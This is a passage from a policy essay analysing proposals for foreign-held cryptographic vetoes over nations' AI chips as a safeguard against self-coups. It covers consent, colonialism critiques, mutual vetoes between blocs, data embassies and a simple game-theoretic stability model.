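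Elster became more doubtful about applying the idea of self-binding to politics. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he accepted that people who write constitutions often want to bind others more than themselves. A governing party that expected to lose the next election might accept a veto held by friendly foreign governments to weaken its successors, who could fairly say that they had never asked to be bound.

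A constitution also restrains elected governments, but it works through the country's own courts and parliament, and the people can amend it. Only voters in Canada or Japan could replace a keyholder from those countries, and they might care more about their own country's exports than about the host state's democracy.

Shared sovereignty offers a different defence. In *Sharing Sovereignty*, Krasner (2004) argued that the usual rules of independence and non-intervention no longer work for collapsed and badly governed states. He suggested that such states could share authority with international organisations or, in some cases, better-governed states. He later explained in *Building Democracy After Conflict* why these states might need outsiders. Their leaders often have little reason to make lasting agreements with their own people, partly because foreign aid and raw material exports provide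 money without the public's cooperation.

AI could give the leaders of rich countries a similar independence if it did the work of soldiers and officials and produced much of the country's income. But Krasner was writing about states whose institutions had already failed. The possibility that a working democracy's institutions might fail later is a much weaker justification for foreign control.

*Sovereignty Sharing in Fragile States* notes that sovereignty-sharing arrangements need help from the officials whose power they are meant to limit. A cryptographic lock would reduce this dependence, because the keyholders would not need any local official's help to refuse to sign. But it would also remove a democratic safeguard, since local officials could no longer stop a foreign decision that most citizens thought was wrong.

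The best answer to the democratic objection is probably a workable right to leave. Britain's voters chose to leave the European Union in 2016, and the country left in 2020. The vote showed that the EU's power over British law still depended on Britain's consent. A foreign veto would be easier to defend if the host could end it through a process that no leader could complete alone, such as votes in two successive parliaments with an election between them. If a majority still wanted to leave after that election, it should be able to, even if the keyholders thought leaving was a terrible mistake.

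### Who can consent when the government is the danger?

International law normally treats a country's government as speaking for the state. Under the International Court of Justice's 1986 Nicaragua judgment, a government may invite foreign intervention but an opposition group may not. In a self-coup, this would let the leader speak for the state while parliament and the courts were trying to remove that leader.

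Hathaway, Brower and colleagues (2013), in *Consent-Based Humanitarian Intervention*, considered a similar problem, when a humanitarian crisis leaves it unclear who represents the state. They proposed asking who has effective control, who is willing to accept the responsibilities of a sovereign government, and whom other states recognise. A leader who had carried out a self-coup would probably do well on the first test, since the army and ministries might still obey. Recognition could take weeks, and the leader's allies might grant it for reasons of their own.

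Consent given in advance would avoid much of this difficulty. Hathaway and colleagues also suggested that a state could sign a treaty of guarantee, which allows other countries to intervene later in specified circumstances. Such a treaty could include the power, proposed earlier, for parliament to tell the keyholders to stop signing. Because the state would already have agreed to that power, parliament would not have to prove during the crisis that it spoke for the country.

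Cyprus shows the danger of letting foreign states protect a constitution. Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the Cypriot constitution in 1960, and their treaty let each act alone to restore it if they could not act together. In July 1974, supporters of union with Greece overthrew the Cypriot president with the backing of Greece's military government. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded five days later, and its troops have stayed in the north of the island ever since. Keyholders could do less damage than an invading army, but they might also use a real constitutional crisis to serve their own interests. To limit this risk, the treaty that gives them the veto could also require them to start signing again when parliament asked.

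The treaty would also need stronger approval at home than international law requires. A government can often bind its country for decades with a narrow majority in parliament. If the treaty is meant to protect the people from future governments, a referendum or constitutional amendment would be much better evidence that they want this protection. Aarne and Petrie suggest that participating states could also write safeguards against abuse of the system into their laws or constitutions.

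### Could the veto spare hospitals and defence?

A veto that stopped every chip could close hospitals and leave the country open to attack. The baseline ruleset, the minimum that chips may always compute, is a way to test whether a narrower veto would work.

Exempting a fixed number of chips would probably fail. Suppose a host has 100,000 chips, of which hospitals and utilities need 5,000 and the armed forces need 15,000. If the veto spares those 20,000, a leader could take them over during a self-coup. If surveillance and policing need only 10,000, the exempt chips would be more than enough.

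Exempting particular jobs is more promising. The keyholders could permanently approve a model that does nothing except look for tumours in medical scans, since it would be useless to the secret police. A hospital might have to run an old version during a shutdown, but this would usually be tolerable for a few months. A general-purpose model would be much harder to approve, because the same model that writes a doctor's letters could also search intercepted messages for signs of dissent. Exemptions would therefore protect a public service less the more it relied on general-purpose models.

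Some defence systems could pass the same test. Software that guides missiles against incoming aircraft is of little use against protesters, but drones and general command systems could be used against either. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a chip could easily tell whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. They add that whoever controls the AI in a largely automated army effectively controls the country. Exempting the army from the veto would therefore leave a leader with the most dangerous tool for a self-coup, while including it would let foreigners weaken the country's defences during a war.

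The host could also object to a shutdown by citing UN norms that protect critical infrastructure. The UN report lets each state decide which infrastructure is critical, and Britain added data centres to its list in 2024. A leader could give the same status to the data centres that run the secret police's systems, so a treaty would need its own list of exemptions.

### What governments have said

Recent government statements about AI and sovereignty suggest that few governments would now agree to a foreign veto. In July 2025, China published a plan for international AI governance that listed respect for sovereignty among its principles. Five days later, its regulator summoned Nvidia over the suspected switch in the H20. In November 2025, EU governments signed a declaration on digital sovereignty that emphasised Europe's freedom to choose its own technology while working with foreign partners.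 The European Commission used similar language after the American order of June 2026.

The American position matters most for Forethought's proposal. In September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is consistent with this position. A jointly held veto over American chips would contradict it, even though members of Congress have proposed remote controls on the chips that other countries buy.

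A reciprocal veto might be easier to accept, because every host would also hold a veto over others. Aarne and Petrie describe a version in which each group of states could disable much of the others' AI computing power. They expect states would seldom do so, but that countries behind in AI could use the threat to make the leaders slow down or share their technology. The United States would therefore have more to lose from this arrangement than countries with less advanced AI.

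## Is foreign control over compute in the Global South a form of colonialism?

A foreign veto would look most like colonialism if a few powerful states could block the use of poorer countries' chips and accepted no veto over their own. The Global South is a loose name for Africa, Latin America and much of Asia, where most countries were once colonies. Most of them have few AI chips, and American companies supply or run many of those. A shared veto could make this dependence less arbitrary, but only if it replaced the power that the US government and American companies already have, which the government has recently been extending.

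### What critics mean by "colonial"

Some critics see control of infrastructure as the colonial element. Kwet (2019), in *Digital colonialism*, used South Africa as a case study to argue that American companies exercise "imperial control" through software, hardware and networks. In a later essay, Kwet wrote that a few companies, most of them American, own the "means of computation", which keeps the South permanently dependent. For example, anyone may legally change free software, but that right is of little use to people whose programs run on a foreign company's computers.

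In *The Costs of Connection*, Couldry and Mejias treat extraction as primary. They argue that companies appropriate human life by collecting data about it, much as Europeans once appropriated land, and they mean this literally. In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (2022), they object that Kwet's theory could be redescribed as ordinary surveillance capitalism in a neo-colonial setting.

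A third version concerns who makes the rules. In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) use "coloniality" for the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. They describe "algorithmic dispossession", in which regulation concentrates power, assets or rights in the hands of a minority. One of their examples is the 2019 G20 summit, where India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on international data flows that they thought neglected their interests.

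A foreign veto would involve little extraction. The host would still own its chips, and keyholders who only signed licences would take no data or labour from it, though that could change if they insisted on knowing what the chips were computing. Kwet's charge fits much better, because the veto would give foreigners control even over machines the host had bought to escape the foreign cloud. Whether the charge made by Mohamed and colleagues applies depends on who writes the grounds for refusing a licence and whether the same grounds apply to everyone.

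The word "colonial" can also obscure more than it explains. Couldry and Mejias report that Antonio Casilli, who studies digital labour, objected that people too easily treat every unequal relationship between countries as neo-colonial. He thought this portrayed formerly colonised countries as victims without agency. Mohamed and colleagues similarly warn about dividing the world into "North and South". India and Chad are both in the Global South, but they would have very different bargaining power over an AI veto.

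### Where the chips are and who runs them

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, separate three questions that governments often treat as one: whether the chips are on a country's territory, who owns the data centres, and who supplies the chips. They examined nine large cloud providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that these companies had 225 cloud regions, or clusters of linked data centres, of which 132, in 33 countries, had AI chips. Only 24 countries had hardware suitable for training models. Brazil was the only country in South America with AI hubs, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

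Ownership was more concentrated than location. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* gives the number of hubs that companies from each place operate:

| | United States | China | Europe | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hubs located there | 26 | 22 | 27 (EU only) | 57 |
| AI hubs run by its companies | 87 | 39 | 6 | 0 |

American companies therefore ran at least 61 of the hubs outside the United States, more than half. The zero is partly due to the method, because the researchers did not count companies from anywhere else. They also counted a hub with a few chips the same as an enormous one, and left out private and government computers. But *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (2025) found a similar result with another method. American companies operated 48% of the 775 data-centre projects it examined outside the United States, weighted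 by investment.

The chips are the hardest part to replace. According to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, only the United States and China had AI chips from domestic suppliers, and American chipmakers supplied over 95% of the world's AI chips. Huawei's recent growth has probably lowered the American share since then, but mainly in China.

For the poorest countries, a lack of computing power is a bigger problem than foreign control over it. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of global cloud exports, and that about 0% of American cloud exports went to low-income countries in 2023. A veto over chips in those countries would block almost nothing. It would matter first in countries such as Brazil, India and South Africa, which have some computing capacity and want much more.

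Companies now market AI sovereignty to governments. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) found 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported the building of "AI factories", ready-made data centres that local telecoms companies often run. OpenAI had 18 national partnerships. Many of these projects keep data in the country and give local developers their first access to advanced chips. But they also deepen reliance on American companies, whose strongest rivals are usually American too. American export controls on Nvidia chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

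### The chip rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, a new American rule made this dependence more obvious. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Johnson writes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had determined that these countries presented a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips being diverted elsewhere.

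The rule makes an exception for qualifying buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Brazil without the licence that a Brazilian competitor needs. The Commerce Department can defend this as a precaution against smuggling, because it can investigate American companies more easily. But the exception also favours American ownership of computers in Brazil, the pattern Kwet calls colonial.

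Another part of the rule applies worldwide. It requires a licence if the seller knows that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The requirement can also apply if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

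The rule is closer to a foreign veto than to an ordinary export licence, because it covers the use of chips another country already has. It doesn't let the American government lock those chips remotely, but the government can threaten the owner's next delivery. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) uses Krasner's term "interdependence sovereignty" for a state's ability to regulate what crosses its borders. A Malaysian data centre that wants to rent computing power to a Chinese company now needs to consider Washington's permission as well as Malaysia's.

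### What southern governments have said and built

Governments in the Global South have mostly asked for more chips of their own and a larger part in making the rules. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments endorsed a declaration on AI that proposed a $60 billion fund, partly for computing infrastructure. In Rio de Janeiro that July, the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India and South Africa, issued a statement that put the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and defended each country's right to make its own rules.

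India has built the most. Its government reported in 2025 that the IndiaAI Mission had made more than 38,000 AI chips available to researchers and companies at a subsidised price of about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. But most of these chips are foreign, so the programme gives India more control over who uses them than over the supply of new ones. India also hosted an international AI summit in February 2026, whose declaration called for wider access to the technology.

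TechRepublic's *Global Divide* reports that Brazil has pledged about $4 billion for AI, and that a $500 million project led by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa aims to build five data centres in Africa. It says even these five centres would meet only a fraction of African demand. In February 2026 Chile launched Latam-GPT, a language model that institutions across Latin America developed together. Its developers trained the first version on Amazon's cloud.

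None of these projects is close to complete independence, and most do not aim for it. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes AI sovereignty as a range, from full domestic control to "managed interdependence" with foreign suppliers. A government that accepts managed interdependence might consider a shared veto if it got chips and some power over others in return. The Kigali and Rio documents suggest that it would object to a veto designed elsewhere and presented as a condition of sale.

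### India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 shows how such an unequal bargain can work. It recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts international inspections. The five may keep their weapons, and the inspections they allow are voluntary.

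India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it thought the treaty lacked the "acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers that the UN General Assembly had asked for in 1965. It objected more to the limits applying only to countries without nuclear weapons than to the limits themselves. In 1998, after India tested several nuclear bombs, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid".

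The treaty did offer members a right to peaceful nuclear technology in return, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but all five still have nuclear weapons and are modernising them. In 2017, partly because they were tired of waiting, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty to ban nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

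Nearly every country in the Global South joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite its unequal terms, probably because each gave up the option of nuclear weapons but gained from its neighbours' promises to do the same. An AI veto meant to prevent self-coups would offer a host less. A veto over Kenya's chips would protect Kenyans against their own government, but would do nothing for Kenya's security unless its neighbours accepted one too.

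The treaty's history also suggests that a powerful country can refuse an unequal arrangement and eventually do well. After India's first nuclear test, in 1974, Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, and the United States later stopped supplying fuel to an American-built power station at Tarapur. France took over the supply in 1982. Sanctions slowed India's civil nuclear industry but did not stop its weapons programme, and in 2008 the main supplier countries gave India an exemption that let them resume nuclear trade with it. Smaller countries could not have expected the same treatment.

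A regime that gave the licensing keys to whichever states make advanced chips today would repeat the 1967 cut-off in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limited nuclear-weapon status to states that had tested a device before that year. It would turn a temporary lead into a permanent right. The treaty's disarmament promise also shows why southern states should be wary of accepting a similar promise in exchange. If the major powers only promised to put their own chips under a veto later, southern states could not force them to do it. Starting both sides' licences on the same day would be safer.

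### Would a shared veto replace the powers that exist now?

One reply to the charge of colonialism is that foreigners can already stop much of the South's computing. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) says the American and Chinese governments have both shown they can "weaponise" the digital hubs their companies run. A quorum of countries, with published grounds for refusal, might be less arbitrary than one president or one company's lawyers.

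A quorum's veto over a country's compute could reduce the risk of a wrongful cutoff if it replaced the existing powers, but would increase that risk if it were added to them. Suppose a country's American supplier has a 10% chance of wrongly cutting it off over ten years, and a quorum has a 5% chance. If the quorum replaced the supplier's power, the risk would fall to 5%. If the country faced both risks, and they were independent, the total would rise to 14.5% (1 − 0.9 × 0.95).

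Replacement would require the United States to promise to keep supplying chips, parts and updates as long as the quorum signed. The November rule moves away from such a promise by adding conditions on countries that thought they could buy freely. Washington could also break the promise. *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that if nobody has computing capacity to fall back on, powerful actors can disregard rules when those rules matter most. It proposes that smaller countries pool some compute. A pool would help after a wrongful cut-off, but it could also help a leader escape a justified one, as chips exempted for hospitals could, unless the pool's managers could also refuse to supply compute.

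### Protection from one's own rulers

A better reply is that the veto is aimed at rulers, and citizens in the Global South may want protection from their rulers as much as anyone does. Guatemala's foreign-backed commission was more popular with the public than with the presidents it investigated. African states have themselves accepted limits on their sovereignty through the founding act of the African Union, which lets the Union intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity.

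However, colonial powers also said they were protecting people. In the General Act of the Berlin Conference of 1885, European governments promised to "watch over the preservation of the native tribes" of Africa and to help suppress slavery. King Leopold II of Belgium used the campaign against the slave trade to justify his rule over the Congo, where his agents then forced people to collect rubber under threat of mutilation and death. A protective purpose is weak evidence that the people being protected agree or will benefit.

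A referendum would be better evidence, but if a country could buy advanced chips only by accepting the veto, a yes vote might mean only that people wanted the chips. Citizens would also need some say over the foreign keyholders, whom they could not vote out.

### Southern keys to northern chips

States in the Global South could hold keys themselves, including keys to chips in rich countries. This would address most of the complaint that rules are being imposed on them, but existing proposals would give them little of this control. None of the nine founding members of Forethought's project is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Aarne and Petrie expect the approvers to be major states or groups of states, so most smaller countries would at best share a seat.

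The United States is very unlikely to let Brazil or the African Union help decide whether data centres in Virginia may run. It has rejected international control over AI and exempted American companies from its own licensing rule for the five countries. China and India would probably refuse too. India has objected for more than half a century to a treaty that would bind it more than it binds others, and it would be unlikely to accept an AI veto with the same fault. If the powerful hosts stay out, southern keyholders would have power mainly over each other.

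A treaty that gave Ghana and the United States identical vetoes over each other's compute would bind Ghana much more tightly, because the United States would be much better placed than most southern hosts to break or replace locked chips. I think it would still be considerably fairer than one that bound only Ghana.

### How much is one shared seat worth?

A seat on an international body's board can give a country little power, as the International Monetary Fund illustrates. In November 2024, the IMF gave sub-Saharan Africa a third seat on its executive board, which now has 25. But votes depend largely on how much money each country contributes. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, so it can block the most important decisions alone, since they need 85%. The roughly 45 African countries that share the three seats don't have enough votes to do this.

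Under a quorum, every key counts equally, so a shared seat might seem stronger. Suppose chips need five of seven signatures, and all the smaller countries together hold one key. Their key decides the outcome only when exactly four of the other six keyholders sign. If each of the six is equally likely to sign or refuse, the chance of that depends heavily on whether they act together:

| How the other six behave | Chance that the shared key decides |
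|---|---|
| All six decide independently | 23% |
| Four act as a bloc, two independently | 12.5% |
| Five act as a bloc, one independently | 0% |

Five close allies could run or stop the chips regardless of what the shared keyholder did, so that keyholder's seat would make the arrangement look more representative without changing any decision.

With three of the seven keys, a fair share, southern states could block a licence for any country's chips, because each licence needs five signatures. But they could not keep their own chips running without two signatures from the other four keyholders. To guarantee their own licences by themselves, they would need five keys.

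Governments that share a seat also have to agree on a decision. The African Union has 55 members, and its position on a self-coup would depend on governments that might fear the same treatment. In December 2015 its security council authorised 5,000 troops for Burundi, where the president's third term had led to widespread violence. Burundi objected, and African leaders dropped the plan the following month. But if a licence expired unless renewed, failure to agree would count as a refusal.

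Requiring regional consent might be a better use of keys held in the Global South than giving the whole South a single seat. Chips in West Africa, for instance, could be shut down only if a West African keyholder also refused to sign, so rich countries could not do it by themselves. Neighbours can be willing to act, as ECOWAS showed in Niger. But if Burundi is the better guide, a regional keyholder would often keep signing for a leader whom the veto was supposed to stop.

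## Which arrangements give a foreign veto the best chance of lasting?

A foreign veto would probably last longest between blocs of states that can stop each other's chips, because a bloc that abused or left the arrangement would put its own chips at risk. But this shared risk could also make the blocs reluctant to act against a self-coup. A country that cannot make its own chips could instead keep its chips abroad. Its government could then neither seize the chips nor break their locks, but it would depend on the state that houses them.

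### Five possible keyholders

A veto can fail because the keyholder will not act, obeys its own government, loses the power by using it, or drives the host to rebuild. The table gives a rough judgement of how likely each failure is under five arrangements:

| Who holds the veto | Will not act | Obeys its own government | Loses the power by using it | Drives the host to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
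| One allied government | Likely | Certain | Likely | Likely |
| One foreign company | Likely | Likely | Very likely | Likely |
| Private individuals in several countries | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| An international body | Very likely | Less likely | Possible | Less likely |
| Blocs with mutual vetoes | Likely in a self-coup | Certain | Less likely | Less likely |

A single allied government could decide quickly, but the host would have to worry about every election and trade dispute in that country. A company would risk losing customers if it misused the veto, but it would also have to obey its home government. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data from American technology companies wherever they store it. The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (2026) reports that on 23 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio ordered American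 diplomats to counter foreign concerns about the law. The Act covers data, not shutdowns, but a government that defends its power over data companies store abroad would probably want similar power over their keys.

Private keyholders in several countries are harder for one government to command. After a disputed refusal, the host could also ask for a new keyholder without abandoning the whole arrangement. But private keyholders have nothing else to bargain with. Ukraine gave up its warheads after the United States and Russia offered money, fuel and promises. A private keyholder, such as a retired judge in Ottawa, could not offer a government any of these while its chips were locked.

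An international body could give hosts a stronger reason not to leave. Belfield proposes an international AI agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, and a chip agreement under which countries without a regulatory system certified by the agency could not import advanced chips. This would be a much stronger deterrent for a host that depends on imported chips than for one that makes its own. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) also propose combining locks on chips with a registry of who owns them and limits on exports and production. They expect the system to collapse if any of these parts is missing, which fits Chad's experience with its oil account, which the oil companies stopped paying into.

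However, Al Ramiah and colleagues want to stop dangerous training runs, but a leader attempting a self-coup may need only finished models. To stop such a leader, a global body would have to extend its mandate to its members' domestic politics. Many members would be authoritarian and reluctant to set a precedent for shutting down a government's computers because it had cancelled an election.

### How mutual vetoes would work

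Suppose two blocs agree that chips in either one need licences signed by both. If one bloc refuses to sign during a tariff dispute, the other can refuse at the next renewal, and both lose their computing power. The arrangement also discourages leaving, because a bloc that unlocked its own chips would give the other a reason to do the same, and would then lose its say over the other's AI. Aarne and Petrie compare this to, but describe it as less explosive (both literally and figuratively) than, a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which states deter each other by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects.

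The threat has to be equal at every moment. If one bloc's licences ran out on the 1st of the month and the other's on the 15th, the first bloc could refuse to sign on the 15th and keep its own chips running for another two weeks. The licences should therefore expire together. The blocs would also need a way to remove a departing bloc's key without its signature, or it could go on blocking the others' chips.

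Rivalry between the blocs could make the locks stronger. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could design and build the sealed enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want an enclosure the other could not open. They would not do the same with the processor that checks the licences, because its maker could hide a flaw in it and use that to restrict the other bloc's chips. Instead, every chip could have two such processors, one from each bloc, and lock if their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie also raise the possibility of dividing the chip supply chain so that no bloc can make chips alone. This would do more than any lock to prevent a rebuild, but both blocs would have to accept permanently a dependence they are now spending heavily to escape.

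### When would rival blocs keep the agreement?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to test whether an agreement of this general kind would last. Two blocs start with an agreement that is worth 1 to each. If one secretly breaks it, the other does the same on finding out, and they race to build the most powerful AI. Let *W* be the value of winning that race, and let losing be worth nothing. The race ends in a catastrophe for both, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI, with probability *D*. The bloc that broke the agreement first wins with probability *F*. Neither bloc gains by breaking the agreement as long as:

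*W* × (1 − *D*) × *F* < 1

If *W* is 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe, *D*, is 10%, breaking the agreement makes sense only if a bloc's chance of winning, *F*, is above 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%. Those are odds of almost three to one. If *W* is 2, the limit falls to about 56%, so a small head start might be enough to justify breaking the agreement. If *D* is high enough, breaking it makes no sense even for a bloc that is sure to win. Aarne and Petrie give this threshold for *D* as 1 ÷ *W*, but their inequality implies 1 − 1 ÷ *W*, which is 33% when *W* is 1.5.

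The result depends heavily on how much states want to win. Aarne and Petrie set *W* at 1.5 as a compromise between states that mostly want to keep what they have and states that value every gain in territory and resources equally. They say *W* could be anywhere from 2 to 10 for the second kind. If *W* is 5, the limit is 22%, and even a bloc with no head start would do better to race. They base the 10% risk of catastrophe partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raised the figure because an uncoordinated race would presumably be more dangerous.

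Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.3, the limit drops from 74% to 68% when *W* is 1.5, and from 56% to 48% when *W* is 2. In the second case, a state would benefit from breaking the agreement even if doing so brought no advantage in the race.

A mutual veto could raise or lower *F*. A bloc that broke the agreement but could not unlock its own chips would lose them when the other refused to sign, so its chance of winning might be only 20%. A bloc that had secretly learned to unlock its chips could keep them running while it stopped the other's, and might have a 90% chance. With the limit at 74%, a bloc would be tempted to break the agreement only if it thought it was at least 77% likely to unlock its chips. With the limit at 56%, a 51% chance would be enough. Aarne and Petrie have a similar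 worry about binding rules, and think an agreement based on inspections would probably be more stable because neither side's chips would be locked and each could respond at once. A mutual veto would therefore need inspections too, so that each bloc could catch the other trying to unlock its chips.

### A leader is not a rival bloc

The model covers rival states, not a leader who turns AI on their own citizens. A leader about to lose office may face prison if they don't win, rather than a tolerable balance of power. If keeping power is worth five times as much as giving it up, *W* is 5. A self-coup need not start an AI race, so *D* could be close to zero. With those values, the leader would go ahead at any chance of success above 20%.

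The other bloc might tolerate a dictator who kept the agreement, and might even prefer one to an unpredictable democracy. If it wanted to help the dictator's opponents, refusing to sign would put its own chips at risk, because the dictator would still hold a key to them. Mutual exposure therefore protects a government that is misbehaving at home as well as one that is the victim of a trade dispute.

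A quorum among several democracies would reduce this problem. Suppose nine countries hold one key each, and chips in any of them need six signatures. Any four countries could stop the chips of a member whose leader had staged a self-coup, but that leader could not stop theirs without three allies. The drawback is weaker protection against abuse, since four countries could also stop the chips of an honest member that had no way to retaliate. Forethought's proposal is closer to a pure mutual veto, because it would give the leaders of every founding country access to the kill switches. If those switches worked in every member's data centres, a dictator in one country could threaten all the others.

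Mutual vetoes exclude small hosts because the large blocs have little reason to give them keys. Aarne and Petrie note that agreement takes longer with more keyholders, and that the keyholder most willing to take risks can block any new restriction. A host such as Ghana would at best share a key, so it would need licences from the great powers but could not refuse them anything by itself. The foreign veto over its compute might still last for decades, but only because Ghana could not build its own chips. Nothing in the arrangement would deter the keyholders from abusing that veto.

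### Placing the chips abroad

A small country could put the chips abroad, out of its own government's reach. The nearest precedent is the data embassy, a data centre that one state controls on another's territory, under legal protection like that of an embassy. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed to set up the first in June 2017, ten years after cyberattacks knocked out Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites. According to e-Estonia's *Data embassy*, the site can run the country's most critical services as well as store backups.

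Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* explains that Estonia wanted a treaty because it was unclear whether a host would treat a rack of servers like a consulate. The treaty's text appears in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill that put it before Luxembourg's parliament. Luxembourg's police, soldiers and officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's approval, except in a fire or similar emergency. Estonia's equipment is immune from legal process, and its data have the status of state archives. If negotiation fails to settle a dispute, three arbitrators decide it, and the third must come from neither country. Either government can end the agreement with 24 months' notice.

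These rules protect Estonia's government from Luxembourg, whereas a veto would have to protect Estonians from their own government. Estonia names the representative who controls access to the site, so after a self-coup the leader could name someone loyal, and Luxembourg would have to let that person in. If the agreement has ended and nobody can identify the authorised representative, Luxembourg must keep the equipment and data safe and hand them only to "a legal representative of the Republic of Estonia". That clause would be useful if a foreign army occupied Estonia and its government fled. It might also help the leader's opponents after a self-coup, but a leader who still ran the foreign ministry could easily avoid it by telling Luxembourg who the representative was.

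A treaty for AI chips could instead require the host to stop them when the home country's parliament asked. The host could do this without a cryptographic lock or waiting for a licence to expire, because it controls the electricity, the cables and the building. The home government could protest, go to arbitration or threaten the host's trade, but it could not send engineers to work on the chips, so it would have to buy or rent others.

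It could also use any chips it had kept at home. In the earlier example, surveillance and policing needed 10,000 of a country's 100,000 chips, so the country would have to place more than 90,000 abroad. Forethought would leave half of its project's computing capacity in the United States, far more than a leader there would need. The idea is therefore much more realistic for a country that has not yet built its data centres. Even then, the leader could use drones and other machines that carry their own chips.

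The home country would depend on the host's goodwill in ordinary times too. *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025), by the law firm CMS, describes a draft Saudi law that would let foreign governments run data centres in Saudi Arabia under their own laws. The Saudi cabinet could end an agreement on national security grounds, or if the two countries broke off diplomatic relations. The draft law's provisions would then continue to apply for 120 days, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In data centres that several foreign customers share, Saudi authorities could also act against hosting that they reasonably considered "interference in the internal affairs of another state". The draft has not become law, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

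A host can also fail without meaning to. Nighat's *Data embassies* (2026) points to the drone strikes of March 2026 on Amazon's data centres in West Asia, which halted airports and closed a stock market. It argues that a data embassy depends on the treaty, the host's stability and the goodwill of the companies that run the equipment, and fails if any of these fails. Even Estonia relied on Microsoft and other foreign companies. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) warns that a host's legal guarantees may not protect a foreign government from embargoes or from a provider that gives scarce computing power to someone else. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) suggests time-limited guarantees so that a surge in the host's own demand does not push its guests out.

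Locks would still be useful on chips abroad, because the host could otherwise seize and use them. If the keyholders lived in other countries, neither the home government nor the host could run the chips alone. The host could still switch the chips off, so the locks would protect the home country from theft but not from a wrongful shutdown.

Two countries could reduce that danger by housing each other's computers. New Kerala's *India, UAE to Explore 'Digital Embassies' for Sovereign Data Security* (2026) reported that India and the United Arab Emirates agreed in January 2026 to explore digital embassies. EnterpriseAM's *How it works* describes the plan as mutual, within a wider partnership on computing power and data centres. If each country had a large share of its chips on the other's soil, each could respond to a wrongful shutdown by shutting down the other's chips, much as two blocs with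 mutual vetoes could. Middle-sized countries with no chip industry could use this arrangement. It would offer less to Monaco, which has little room to house another country's computers in return for the e-embassy it opened in Luxembourg in 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

### Domestic keyholders beside foreign ones

Wherever the chips are, some of the keyholders could be citizens of the country the veto protects, such as its chief justice, the speaker of its parliament and the leader of the opposition. They would recognise a power grab sooner than foreigners would, and they would have to live with the effects of a shutdown. Their support would also make it harder for a leader to dismiss a refusal as foreign interference. But the leader could arrest or threaten them, which is why the arrangement includes foreign keyholders.

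Adding domestic keys to a single quorum can weaken the veto, because each one the government captures is one fewer foreign signature it needs. Two separate quorums would avoid this if the chips needed approval from both, but foreigners alone could still stop the chips, and a renewal could fail by accident in more ways. If approval from either group were enough, foreigners could not abuse their power, but a leader would only have to capture the domestic group.

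I think a better rule would let domestic keyholders change how many foreign refusals it takes to stop the chips. Suppose there are three domestic keyholders and five foreign ones. If all three domestic keyholders sign, the chips need only two foreign signatures to run, so four foreign refusals would stop them. If any domestic keyholder refuses, the chips need four foreign signatures, so two foreign refusals would stop them.

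Suppose that in ordinary times each foreigner has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing at any renewal, and the domestic keyholders all sign. In a self-coup, each foreigner has a 60% chance of refusing, and each domestic keyholder has a 40% chance of refusing despite the pressure. If everyone decides independently, the mixed rule does better on both counts than a purely foreign quorum:

| Rule | Chips stop in a self-coup | Chips stop wrongly at a renewal |
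|---|---|---|
| Three of five foreigners must refuse | 68% | 0.9% |
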